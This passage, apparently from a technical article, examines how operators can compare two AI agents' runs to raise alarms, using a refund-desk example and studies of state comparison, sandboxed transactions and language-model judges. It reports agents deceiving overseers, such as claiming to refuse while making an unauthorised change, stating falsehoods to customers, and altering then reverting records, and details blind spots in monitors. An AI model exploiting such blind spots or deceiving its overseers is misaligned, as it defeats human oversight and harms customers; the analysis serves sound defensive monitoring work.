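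Scoring each step separately doesn't help when a step has several good options. *GUI-Libra* (2026) explains why, using a step with three possible actions: the demonstrated one, another valid one, and an invalid one. The match rate measures only how often the agent picks the demonstrated action, so it can't show whether the agent's other choices are valid.

Suppose one agent at the refund desk issues the expected refund in 60% of cases and properly hands over the other 40%. A second agent issues the expected refund in 70% of cases and pays the wrong amount in 30%. A check that flags any action other than the expected refund flags the first agent more often (40% against 30%), even though only the second agent makes mistakes. The number of flags is therefore a poor way to choose between agents.

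Leung and colleagues estimate that about 30% of AndroidControl, a widely used phone benchmark, has ambiguous instructions, valid actions missing from the reference, or errors. After they corrected the tasks and accepted any tap inside the right button, the best model's score rose from around 60% to 76.5%.

That increase probably overstates the problem. The researchers looked for faulty tasks only among those that three strong agents had all failed, so their corrections could raise scores but were unlikely to lower them. A language model proposed the corrections, and human experts checked only a sample. Some of the increase came from rewriting unclear instructions, which is unrelated to alternative routes.

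*A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) also reports that human reviewers often give agents higher scores than trajectory matching does, because annotators can't list every possible route. In one example from *BacktrackAgent* (2025), an agent matched the reference on only one of three steps and still reached the right final page. None of these studies compared two live agents, so their error rates may not carry over to an alarm that compares two agents' actions. But the same problem could arise there, because a second agent's run, like a human demonstration, is only one of the possible routes.

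### When the order matters

Exact matching is appropriate when taking the right actions in the wrong order is a mistake. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises an action. ADK recommends its exact mode for fixed workflows and for tasks where a small change in order or parameters could lead to a very different result.

The refund desk has one such rule, which requires the eligibility check to come before the refund. An agent that paid the $85 first and checked afterwards would make the same calls as the second agent, with the same arguments. Unordered matching, Jaccard distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence would all treat the two runs as identical. Strict and in-order matching would both report a mismatch.

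The desk can catch this without fixing the order of every step. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker flags a refund if no successful eligibility check came before it, regardless of the order of the other steps. A comparator could similarly require the two agents' writes to match exactly and the necessary checks to come first, while ignoring the order of everything else. It would flag R2 and R3 and not flag R1, but it would still raise a false alarm on R4.

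Giving the comparator more than one reference fixes R4. *ElderBench* collects several human demonstrations of each task and merges them into a graph, in which any path to the final state counts as a success. Mohammadi's sequence rule similarly accepts either a refund or an escalation at the fifth step. If the refund desk's comparator also accepted a hand-off, it would get all four cases right.

*ElderBench* merges two routes wherever their screens match, but a refund screen may look the same whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. A graph that merged routes there could accept R2, so the comparator would have to record which checks the agent has made as well as what is on the screen. Each added reference also covers only a route that somebody has thought of, so the comparator will still flag an agent that finds a new and good one.

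## Is it enough to compare the results?

A comparator can also ignore the agents' calls and compare the states those calls produce. If two agents issue the same $85 refund by different routes, the shop's records end up the same and the comparator reports no difference. This method, state comparison, is common in agent testing. τ-bench, for example, compares the database at the end of a run with the one its designers expected.

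### Recording and comparing states

The software records the state before and after a run, removes details that vary harmlessly, and compares what remains. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark built on the interfaces of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar, takes a snapshot of each table before and after the run. It uses each record's unique key to match its old and new versions, and lists the records that the agent inserted, deleted or updated.

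Let $\Delta_P$ be the list of changes from the primary agent's steps and $\Delta_S$ the list from the second agent's. Let $N$ be the rule that removes harmless details. The comparator raises an alarm if

$$N(\Delta_P) \neq N(\Delta_S)$$

At the refund desk, the second agent's run might insert refund number 5512 for $85 at 14:02, with the note "Return received, fee deducted". R1 might insert refund number 5513 for $85 at 14:03, with the note "Refund less restocking fee". Once $N$ removes the refund number, the time and the note, the two lists are the same.

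How much to remove depends on the environment. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, reset a simulated company's database before every run and found that only timestamps varied when the same calls ran again. Even the generated identifiers matched. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, had to allow for more variation when live agents shopped, so they ignored the order of new cart items and differences in their identifiers, but still checked the number of items. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that raw logs of database changes can differ even if the final records agree, for example when one run makes a redundant update. It therefore sorts the final records and compares those.

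Removing too much from the comparison can hide harm. One of Khurdi's tasks involves a change that needs approval from an advisory board, so the agent should stop and wait. Across three of the models tested, 20 runs did damage, and 18 of those left the change's status alone but edited text such as its description or closing notes. A comparator that ignored all free text would have missed those 18 runs.

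### Why the order stops mattering

Write $s \cdot a$ for the state that results from taking step $a$ in state $s$. Two steps commute in state $s$ if either order leaves the same state:

$$(s \cdot a) \cdot b = (s \cdot b) \cdot a$$

If a trajectory contains $a$ followed directly by $b$, and the two commute, swapping them leaves the state after the pair unchanged. The remaining steps then start from the same state and lead to the same final state. Any number of swaps between neighbouring steps that commute therefore preserves the final state, so state comparison treats all the resulting trajectories as equivalent.

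Computer scientists have used this idea since the 1980s to analyse programs that do several things at once. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (2023) describes it as a "sound (but incomplete)" account of correct reorderings, meaning it accepts only correct ones but doesn't find them all. State comparison treats more runs as equivalent than swapping does. If one agent corrects a customer's street and then the postcode, and another replaces the whole address at once, neither run is a reordering of the other, but the final record is the same.

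Whether two steps commute can depend on the state. Refunds of $85 and $30 to different customers commute if the shop's refund account can cover both. If the account holds only $100, whichever refund comes first goes through and the other fails.

Reads are a special case because they leave the state alone. If $r$ is a read, then $s \cdot r = s$, so for any other step $a$

$$(s \cdot r) \cdot a = s \cdot a = (s \cdot a) \cdot r$$

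A read therefore commutes with everything, so state comparison accepts R1. But the same equation also implies that moving the eligibility check to after the refund, or leaving it out, doesn't change the result, so state comparison doesn't flag R2 either.

A stricter definition fixes part of this. It treats two steps as independent only if each also returns the same answer whichever runs first. Looking up the order and reading the policy pass this test. The eligibility check and the refund fail it, because a refunded order is no longer eligible for a refund. A comparator that allowed only swaps of independent steps would accept R1 and flag both a late check and a missing one.

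Somebody then has to determine which steps are independent. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use several tools at once, counts two calls as independent if, given the state at that point, neither depends on the other. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) estimates the necessary order from past successful runs that took the same actions in different orders. If nearly all of those runs happened to use one order, the estimate could easily include ordering constraints that the task doesn't require.

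### Running the second agent's step in a copy

State comparison needs both agents' results, but nobody carries out the second agent's steps. If the alarm is to come before any harm, the comparison must also happen before the primary agent's step takes effect. The operator must therefore predict the results or produce them somewhere safe.

Prediction works for simple tools. A short program can work out that an $85 refund adds one refund record and marks the order as refunded. But a call describes only the change it requests, and a database may contain triggers, which are instructions that run automatically when a record changes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent makes an approved change, marking an invoice as paid, and a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. A prediction based on the call alone would leave out the notification.

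Their system, EffectMatch, produces the result instead. It relies on database transactions, which group changes so that they all take effect together or all disappear. EffectMatch runs the agent's command inside a transaction, records every change, and compares the changes with a list that somebody approved beforehand. It makes them permanent only if the two match. An operator could adapt this to two agents:

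1. Lock the tables that either step could change.
2. Run the second agent's step in a transaction, record the changes, and cancel the transaction.
3. Run the primary agent's step in a new transaction, record the changes, and hold it open.
4. If the changes match, make them permanent. Otherwise, cancel them and raise an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 simulated shopping, support and travel tasks. It accepted all 36 correct runs and blocked all 117 runs in which a deliberate fault had changed the outcome. Duplicating a write changed the outcome in only 9 of 36 runs. EffectMatch blocked those 9 and accepted the other 27. A simpler safeguard, which discarded an agent's work whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 9 bad runs and blocked 12 of the good ones.

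These results show that the recording works, but a second agent would be a weaker reference. The researchers had worked out the one correct result of each task in advance, so every difference from it was an error. The approved list also exposes unwanted triggers. If two agents both mark the invoice as paid, both will set off the trigger and their results will match, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

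During each run, EffectMatch keeps the tables locked until it accepts or cancels the changes, so other staff and programs can't update them. Leaving a transaction open until a person answers an alarm could stop work in a busy shop, so the procedure above cancels it first. After approval, the software would have to run the step again and check that nothing relevant had changed.

Other copying methods avoid the locks. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a database that can create a separate branch of a table, let an agent change the branch, and list the differences between the two versions. Many agents also work outside databases. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a paper on improving tool-using agents, lists how it isolates four environments and the limitations of each comparison.

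| Environment | How it is isolated | What is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | Fresh clone | Some kinds of object and some large tables |
| Web browser | Separate browser session | Tasks that leave nothing to observe afterwards |
| Notion workspace | Duplicate workspace | Linked views and pages stored in a different form |
| GitHub repository | Separate repository | Tasks that the tools or checking software don't support |

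*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the end states of recorded runs by repeating the agents' actions. This could be done locally for files and databases, but desktop tasks needed separate cloud machines. Tasks whose screens changed unpredictably, for instance because of pop-up windows, were dropped. The effort seems worthwhile, because language-model judges that could use tools and inspect the environment scored 0.13 higher on average than judges without that access, on a 0-to-1 scale that reflects both missed successes and false ones.

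Some systems offer no safe copy. For example, a card company's payment service may not let a shop try out a refund and then cancel it. Zhang and colleagues send such requests through a gateway that controls what goes out, and inspect the result afterwards. If the service accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, the true state is unknown, so EffectMatch has a third verdict, "indeterminate", which stops any work that depends on the result. The refund desk could do the same, or compare the two requests before sending one.

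People can't be copied either. If the second agent would have asked the customer a question, nobody knows what the customer would have answered, so the rest of its trajectory is guesswork.

Khurdi's results suggest that an operator can't fully avoid these costs by testing the agent thoroughly before using it. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one of 20 tasks, and in only 5 of 32 runs of that task, so a single run of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time. No task in the study produced damage on every run.

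### What the final state leaves out

R2 is the simplest example of a miss, and Mohammadi's simulated desk has many like it. Of the 300 faulty runs Mohammadi constructed, 175 still ended with the right refund or hand-off, so checking only that outcome would miss 58% of the faulty runs. That share depends on which faults Mohammadi chose to insert and isn't an estimate of how often agents commit them.

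Reading private data doesn't change the records either. If the primary agent looked through a stranger's order history before issuing the correct refund, its final state would still match the second agent's. The database also wouldn't change if the agent told the customer what it found there, or said something false. Cao and colleagues examined two airline runs that earned full marks even though the agent made a false statement. In one, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up and found that she was a regular member, but then passed her to a human with a note describing her as Gold, and the human might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In the other, the agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

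Such statements are a large part of what a database comparison misses. Depending on the model, false statements about policy or data made up 35% to 65% of the violations that Cao and colleagues found in successful airline runs.

An agent can also make a harmful change and then reverse it. Suppose a customer returns an item too late. The primary agent moves the delivery date forward so that the order passes the eligibility check, issues the refund, and changes the date back. Comparing the states before and after would show an ordinary refund, but a log of every write would show the two date changes. Reversing a change may not undo the harm. Khurdi notes that resetting a record does not supply an authorisation that the agent never obtained.

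An agent may cause harm that the software doesn't record. The refund desk's database wouldn't show that an agent had saved customers' card details to a file or attacked another company's website. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging agents by outcomes alone, citing a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside servers during an evaluation.

The recording itself can fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer. The broken checks looked for parts of pages that had moved or disappeared, and they lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. In a test with a fixed answer, a broken check tends to fail good runs. A comparison between two agents could instead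 report a false match if the recorder finds nothing in either copy.

Finally, harm can happen before the comparison does. If an agent suspends a customer's account while it works and then reactivates it, the account ends up as it was, but the customer may have been locked out for an hour. State comparison does catch R3, but if it runs only at the end of the task, the shop will already have lost $15.

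### Audits of final-state checks

Several audits have measured how often final-state checks give credit to runs that don't deserve it. Some τ-bench tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a run passes if the database stays unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

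The same weakness affects a comparison between two agents. If the second agent correctly refuses a request, it leaves the database unchanged. A primary agent that crashes, promises a refund it never issues, or reads a stranger's records also leaves the database unchanged, so its result would match the refusal.

Cao and colleagues recalculated τ-bench scores without the corrupt successes. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 60% to 44%, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 40% to 9%. The ranking on the retail tasks also changed. Mistral had led Kimi K2 Thinking 68% to 61%, but trailed it 16% to 27% after the recalculation.

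*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which it had earned a perfect score. Not all of these violations would justify an alarm. Across a larger set of Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations the paper counts were breaches of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Breaking that rule needn't affect the customer.

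In Khurdi's study, the original benchmark's checks for the approval task tested only whether a related incident had been reopened and whether the change's status had stayed the same. Across all the published results for that task, 58 runs did damage. The checks failed the 37 that altered the status and passed the other 21.

But comparing the whole database can also catch harm that a transcript hides. In 12 of 16 runs of this task, Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorised change and said it had refused. A judge that believed the final reply would have called those runs safe. Most of the other models made the change openly, so this deception may be rare.

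### When two good results differ

The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm when two results differ but both are acceptable, as in R4. Removing timestamps or sorting records won't prevent this, because a refund and a hand-off will still be different results.

Even occasional hand-offs can cause many false alarms. If each agent hands over 10% of cases, independently of the other, exactly one of them will do so in

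$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

of cases. The real figure would be lower if both agents tended to hand over the same difficult cases.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a test's answer key include every state that a successful run could reach. A single run of a second agent supplies only one state, and even repeated runs may never produce an acceptable result that the primary agent prefers.

The published tests don't show how common this problem is. In a larger experiment on 206 tasks, EffectMatch raised no false alarms on 618 correct runs. But the reference for each task was the saved result of a correct run, and the tested runs replayed fixed calls, so the experiment didn't test whether EffectMatch would reject a different but equally good result.

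### Repairs

One way to reduce false alarms is to focus on what the primary agent did that it shouldn't have, more than on what it left undone. This requires comparing the two states across the whole environment, including records unrelated to the task. Khurdi compares the full database with a list of permitted changes. A run that fails at its task but makes only authorised changes counts as a failure, and one that makes an irreversible change outside its task counts as damage.

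At the refund desk, allowing a hand-off as well as the $85 refund removes the false alarm on R4, just as it does when the comparator matches actions. But a comparator that ignores omissions won't flag an agent that does nothing, so the desk should still require one of the two outcomes.

Checkpoints address the other weakness by testing for intermediate results. Wang and colleagues divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 each. A language model correctly judged whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. But people spent more than 5,000 hours checking the subgoals and labeling the runs used to test the judge. The researchers also kept only tasks in which each subgoal depended on earlier ones. A fixed sequence of checkpoints would be less suitable if the order were optional, as it is in R1.

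Checkpoints can still miss what an agent does between them. Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps unrelated to the current subgoal but still completed every subgoal. A harmful step among those steps could go unnoticed.

Rules can cover the whole trajectory. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks an agent's calls against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else. It records each call's tool name, arguments, result and position, which is enough to express the desk's rule that a successful eligibility check must come before any refund. That rule catches R2.

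The table shows how the repairs change the results at the refund desk.

| Method | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk | False alarms | Missed harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 1 |
| With a hand-off also permitted | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 1 |
| With the eligibility rule | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 0 |
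| With both | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 0 |

Without repairs, state comparison does worse on these four cases than unordered matching, which also raises one false alarm but misses nothing. However, state comparison tolerates extra lookups and different tools, which are likely when separate teams build the two agents and would cause false alarms in unordered matching. The repairs come from the desk's written policy rather than the second agent, and they don't cover what the agent tells the customer.

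## Can a language model tell whether two different routes are equivalent?

Matching tool calls and comparing records both require someone to write rules in advance, such as which arguments to ignore or which fields to remove. An equivalence judge is a language model that reads two steps or trajectories and decides whether they are equivalent, without needing such rules. It can recognise that two differently worded searches look for the same fact, and it can read what each agent told the customer, which a database comparison leaves out. But it can also be wrong, and its error rate depends heavily on the question it is asked.

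### From single answers to trajectories

A language model asked the same question five times may give five differently worded answers that mean the same thing. Counting each wording as a different answer would make the model look much less certain than it is. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a solution called semantic entropy, which Bouchard and Chauhan cite as a forerunner of their work on agents.

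Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be true as well. The entailment has to run both ways. "We refunded $85 and emailed a receipt" entails "We refunded $85", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, so they belong in different groups. In its simplest form, if a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the entropy is

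$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If four of the five answers mean the same thing and one differs, the entropy is 0.72. If every wording counted as its own group, it would be 2.32, the highest possible value for five answers.

A small classifier can check whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. That is enough for a question with a short answer, but an agent's final message may not match what it did. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore used two methods to compare runs. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that two final messages did not contradict each other. They also gave both transcripts to a judge model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and asked it whether the runs reached the same outcome. The transcripts included every message, every tool call with its arguments, and shortened tool outputs. The judge did not see the benchmark's hidden instructions or score.

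### Outcome, intent and permission

An operator could ask an equivalence judge whether two runs had the same outcome, whether the agents were trying to do the same thing, or whether the runs were equally permissible. The answers can differ for the same pair of runs. The table shows what would happen at the refund desk for each question if the judge always answered correctly and every "no" raised an alarm.

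| Question | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk | False alarms | Missed harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome? | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Same intent? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Equally permissible? | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 0 |

Bouchard and Chauhan instruct the judge to compare the net effect of each run and to ignore differences in wording, the order of tool calls, and extra lookups or checks. A judge that follows these instructions would give the same verdicts as state comparison without repairs. It would raise an alarm on R4 because, under the instructions, handing a case over is not equivalent to completing it.

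The judge would also overlook a harmful change that the agent later reverses, such as moving a delivery date to make an order eligible. The transcript shows the change and its reversal, but only the end result counts under the judge's instructions.

Intent is more useful for comparing individual steps. If one agent reads the policy while the other looks up the order, the steps return different information but prepare for the same refund. But the judge's answer depends on how broadly it describes the goal. "Refund the customer what she is owed" covers R3, because the agent may have forgotten the restocking fee. "Settle the return" also covers R4. With either description, the judge would miss the $15 overpayment, because an agent can have the right aim and still make a mistake.

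Asking whether two runs are equally permissible gives the right result in all four cases, but the judge can answer only if it has the desk's rules. The question also misses violations that both runs share. If both skip the eligibility check, they are equally impermissible, so the comparison doesn't flag them. A judge that has the rules could catch this by checking the primary agent's run against them separately.

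### How often the outcome judge is right

Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models as agents: GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The models attempted 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model did every task once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7. The judge compared the first run with each of the other three.

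The retail and airline tasks each have an expected final database, so the researchers could check the judge's verdicts. They counted two runs as equivalent if both reached the expected database and as different if only one did. Over 1,365 such pairs, the judge had a recall of 0.93, meaning it wrongly called about 7% of the equivalent pairs different, which would be false alarms. Its precision was 0.88, so about 12% of the pairs it called equivalent were not.

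That 12% depends on how many equivalent pairs were in the test, so it isn't the share of real differences that the judge misses. A separate breakdown of all three τ²-bench domains gives that share more directly, along with the edit-based similarity score for the runs' action types.

| Result of the two runs | Number of pairs | Share the judge called equivalent | Average similarity of action types |
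|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 95% | 0.74 |
| One succeeded | 1,029 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Both failed | 1,918 | 40% | 0.52 |

The judge wrongly called 22% of pairs equivalent when one run had succeeded and the other had failed. It still distinguished these mixed pairs from pairs in which both runs succeeded much more clearly than the similarity score did. Its accuracy varied by task. On the airline tasks, it called only 87% of the successful pairs equivalent, a false-alarm rate of 13%.

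In 46% of the pairs, both runs failed. The accuracy check excludes these pairs because the expected database can't show whether two wrong results are the same. An operator would want an alarm whenever the primary agent fails, and the judge would have raised one in about 60% of these cases. In the rest, the two runs may have made the same mistake, or the judge may have missed a difference between their mistakes.

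The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 7% at a refund desk. All the pairs came from repeated runs of a single agent, and two separately built agents are likely to differ more in their tools and wording. Each task also had only one correct final database, so no pair contained two acceptable but different outcomes. The test therefore didn't cover cases like R4, which the judge's instructions would turn into a false alarm every time. The database check also can't show whether the judge was right about what the agents told the customer.

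A more capable judge made little difference. Gemini Flash, a larger model than Flash-Lite, gave the same verdict as Flash-Lite on 91% of the airline pairs, though the two models come from the same family and may share some errors. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the three comparisons for each task cost about $0.002 in total with the smaller judge. The extra agent runs cost much more, but an operator who has a second agent is already paying for at least one of them.

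### Whether agreement predicts success

Bouchard and Chauhan built the judge mainly to predict failures. Their trajectory equivalence rate is the share of the three repeated runs that the judge labeled equivalent to the first. They tested whether a high rate predicted that the first run had succeeded, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

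The judge averaged 0.686 across the models and sets of tasks. Simple comparisons of action types averaged 0.705, and comparisons of the final messages averaged 0.603. This unfairly favors action types, because their average uses the best of four scores for each model and set of tasks. On the airline tasks, the judge did better than the best simpler comparison for three models and worse for two, but there were only 50 tasks and none of the differences was clearly larger than chance.

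Failed runs tend to be longer, and an even simpler measure, the number of turns the agent took, gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.78 on the airline tasks. It scored higher than the judge for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the judge scored 0.868 and the turn count 0.70.

The judge's advantage over comparing final messages may be that it is less sensitive to style. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini on the retail tasks through two different interfaces for calling tools. The judge's AUROC barely changed (0.759 and 0.761), while the AUROC for comparing final messages fell from 0.762 to 0.716. Two agents from different teams are likely to differ in style too.

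These scores are low partly because an agent can agree with itself and still be wrong. On tasks that a model never solved in four attempts, the judge called 40% of the repeated runs equivalent to the first, the same share as on tasks that the model solved only some of the time. For GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, the AUROC fell to 0.342, so more agreement went with more failure. That model solved only 11% of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another. The exact AUROC is uncertain because there were only 12 successful runs.

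The averages also rely on three comparison runs. With only one, the judge's average AUROC on τ²-bench fell from 0.68 to 0.63. An operator with only one other agent has just one run to compare against, although a run from an independently built agent may be more informative than a rerun of the first agent.

### Judging one run against a procedure

Mohammadi tested judges that read a single run and decide whether it contains a fault. This is closer to the question about permission, because the judges received the support desk's written procedure. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 with one deliberate fault. There were six types of fault, with 50 examples of each:

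- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy
- reading the policy for a product code that the agent invented
- issuing a refund without the eligibility check
- refunding an unauthorised amount
- stopping before the case was finished
- adding an invented promise to the reply

The judges were Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Mohammadi gave one version of the Qwen judge only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and gave another the whole run with instructions to check each step. Mohammadi also tested a majority vote over three attempts by the step-checking judge, and included the existing checker with eight fixed rules for comparison.

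Some judges flag a lot of runs whether or not they contain a fault, so the share of faults that a judge flags can be misleading. Paired discrimination corrects for this. Each faulty run $\tau_i$ is a copy of a correct run $\tau_i^0$ with one change. If $f$ is 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it doesn't, then over $n$ pairs

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

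A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and about 0 if it flags everything or flags at random. In the table, "hidden faults" are faults that left the refund or hand-off correct.

| Judge | All faults flagged | Hidden faults flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 43% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 14B, reply only | 61% | 45% | 33% | 0.16 |
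| 14B, checks each step | 86% | 77% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 14B, vote of three | 84% | 76% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B, checks each step | 99% | 98% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B judge caught almost every fault, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it would be useless as an alarm. Its low score might come from the prompt rather than the model's size, since Mohammadi tried only one prompt on it.

The reply-only judge shows why the pairing matters. Four of the six faults left the reply the same as in the correct run, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its paired discrimination for these faults was zero.

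Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate doesn't fully correct for false alarms. The reply-only judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of correct ones, a difference of 28 percentage points. The difference is only 16 points when each faulty run is compared, as it should be, with the correct version of the same case. The two figures differ because the judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct hand-offs in three other kinds of case, and some of the faults could occur only in cases where a refund was due.

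### What the step-checking judge caught

The step-checking judge flagged every example of the four faults that left the reply unchanged, including all 50 refunds without an eligibility check. Half of those refunds were still for the right amount, as in R2. The judge also flagged all 50 refunds of an unauthorised amount, as in R3, but the runs with unauthorised amounts contained an extra clue because the reply still stated the correct amount. When Mohammadi let a language model run the desk, its replies always stated the amount it had actually refunded.

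Mohammadi also tested whether the improvement came from the extra information or from the instruction to check each step. When the judge saw the whole run but was asked only whether the reply was acceptable, its paired discrimination on the four faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was also told to check each step. It still caught every missing eligibility check and wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Asking the judge to check each step without showing it the steps did not help.

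None of the 100 correct runs raised a false alarm, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. But this is weak evidence about benign differences, because every correct run followed the same script, with the steps in the same order and a handover only when the customer was ineligible. The test contained nothing like R1 or R4.

The 60 cases that a language model handled are a better test of variation. The rules and the outcome check found faults in 13 of these runs, all of which stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, along with 4 of the 47 runs that passed the checks, in each of which the agent had repeated a call. The 7 faulty runs it missed all stopped after looking up the order and gave a reply that sounded like a resolution. In the same round of testing, it caught 44 of 50 deliberate early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also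 18 of the 47. Deliberate faults may therefore be easier to catch than natural ones, though these numbers are small and the same 14B model both ran the desk and judged the runs.

Taking a majority vote over three attempts did not help. The judge caught slightly fewer hidden faults, and the time per run rose from about 10 seconds to 30. A majority vote can only correct mistakes that vary between attempts. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, the judge had not flagged 32 in any of the three attempts.

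The judge detected faults more reliably than it explained them. It named the wrong type for 29% of the 257 faults it found. It identified the exact step whenever the fault was a step the agent had taken, so a person reviewing a flagged fault would usually know where to look but might get a misleading reason.

These results all come from two small models released in 2024 and a single simulated desk. They can also change with the software that runs the model, even if the agent stays the same. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of that software, the same prompt flagged 23 of the correct runs instead of 33. An operator would need to retest a judge after any such update.

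A judge can also check a run without requiring a fixed procedure. *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that answer questions about videos, lists the evidence each answer requires but lets the agent choose how to find it. A language model then grades the run against this list. At the refund desk, the list might include the customer's identity, the order's eligibility and the restocking fee. R1 would pass regardless of the order in which the agent gathered this evidence, and R2 would fail. R3 would need a separate check, because the agent gathered all the required evidence but then paid the wrong amount.

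### What judges overlook

The step-checking judge was poor at checking what the agent told the customer. It flagged only 9 of the 50 replies with an invented promise. There were four different promises. The judge flagged one of them, an apology that offered a voucher, all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly and gave its confidence as 92%. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its written reasoning and accepted it.

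*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with a stronger judge. The researchers asked models the same questions in several languages and compared the reasoning that led to each correct answer. Bilingual readers rated pairs of explanations as the same, partially different or substantially different. GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, rated 60 English and Chinese pairs with the same instructions and never chose "substantially different".

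GPT-5.6 matched the majority of the human readers on 42% of pairs and was within one level of them on 96%. In one pair, the first explanation ruled out every option of a multiple-choice question and the second went straight to the answer. All the readers considered these substantially different, but GPT-5.6 labeled them the same. GPT-5.6 never gave any of the pairs the strongest label, so an alarm that required that label would not have gone off.

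GPT-5.6 might still catch harmful actions. It was comparing explanations rather than tool calls, and every answer was correct, so many of the differences were probably harmless. The readers agreed with each other only 63% of the time, which suggests that people also find it hard to judge whether two explanations use "the same reasoning". Narrower questions seem to be easier. When Wang and colleagues divided computer tasks into subgoals, a language model was almost as accurate as a second person at judging whether the agent had completed each one.

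Sun and colleagues also tested a cheaper alternative to a judge, which converts each whole response into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. The scores had no clear relationship with the readers' ratings. Matching the responses step by step tracked the ratings at least as well as GPT-5.6 did, but the sample was too small to show that it was more accurate.

Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers may reveal some shared failures. Among pairs that gave the same answer, the quarter with the least similar steps contained 44% of the cases in which both answers were wrong, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Most of this link between dissimilar steps and wrong answers seems to come from the difficulty of the questions, which also explained part of the link in Mehta's experiment. Comparing the steps could still help an operator choose which runs with matching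 answers to review.

The order in which a judge reads two responses can also affect its verdict. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged copies of good written answers in known ways and asked a 7B model which version was better, showing it each pair in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same on only 63% of pairs in English and 48% in Swahili. The test used ten original answers per language and asked which version was better, so the results may not apply to judgments of equivalence. But equivalence doesn't depend on order, so an operator can test for this bias by swapping the two runs and counting how often the verdict changes.

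KC also warns of "argument blindness", in which a judge prefers a smooth-looking trajectory despite a wrong value in one of its tool calls. The paper describes a test for this but doesn't report results on agents. Mohammadi found that the risk depends on the instructions. The 14B judge caught all 50 invented product codes when told to check each step, but only 32 when it saw the same steps and was told to judge the reply. An operator could test an equivalence judge in a similar way by copying the record of a correct $85 refund, changing the amount to $100, and asking the judge whether the two runs are equivalent.

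## How large a difference should be tolerated before an alarm?

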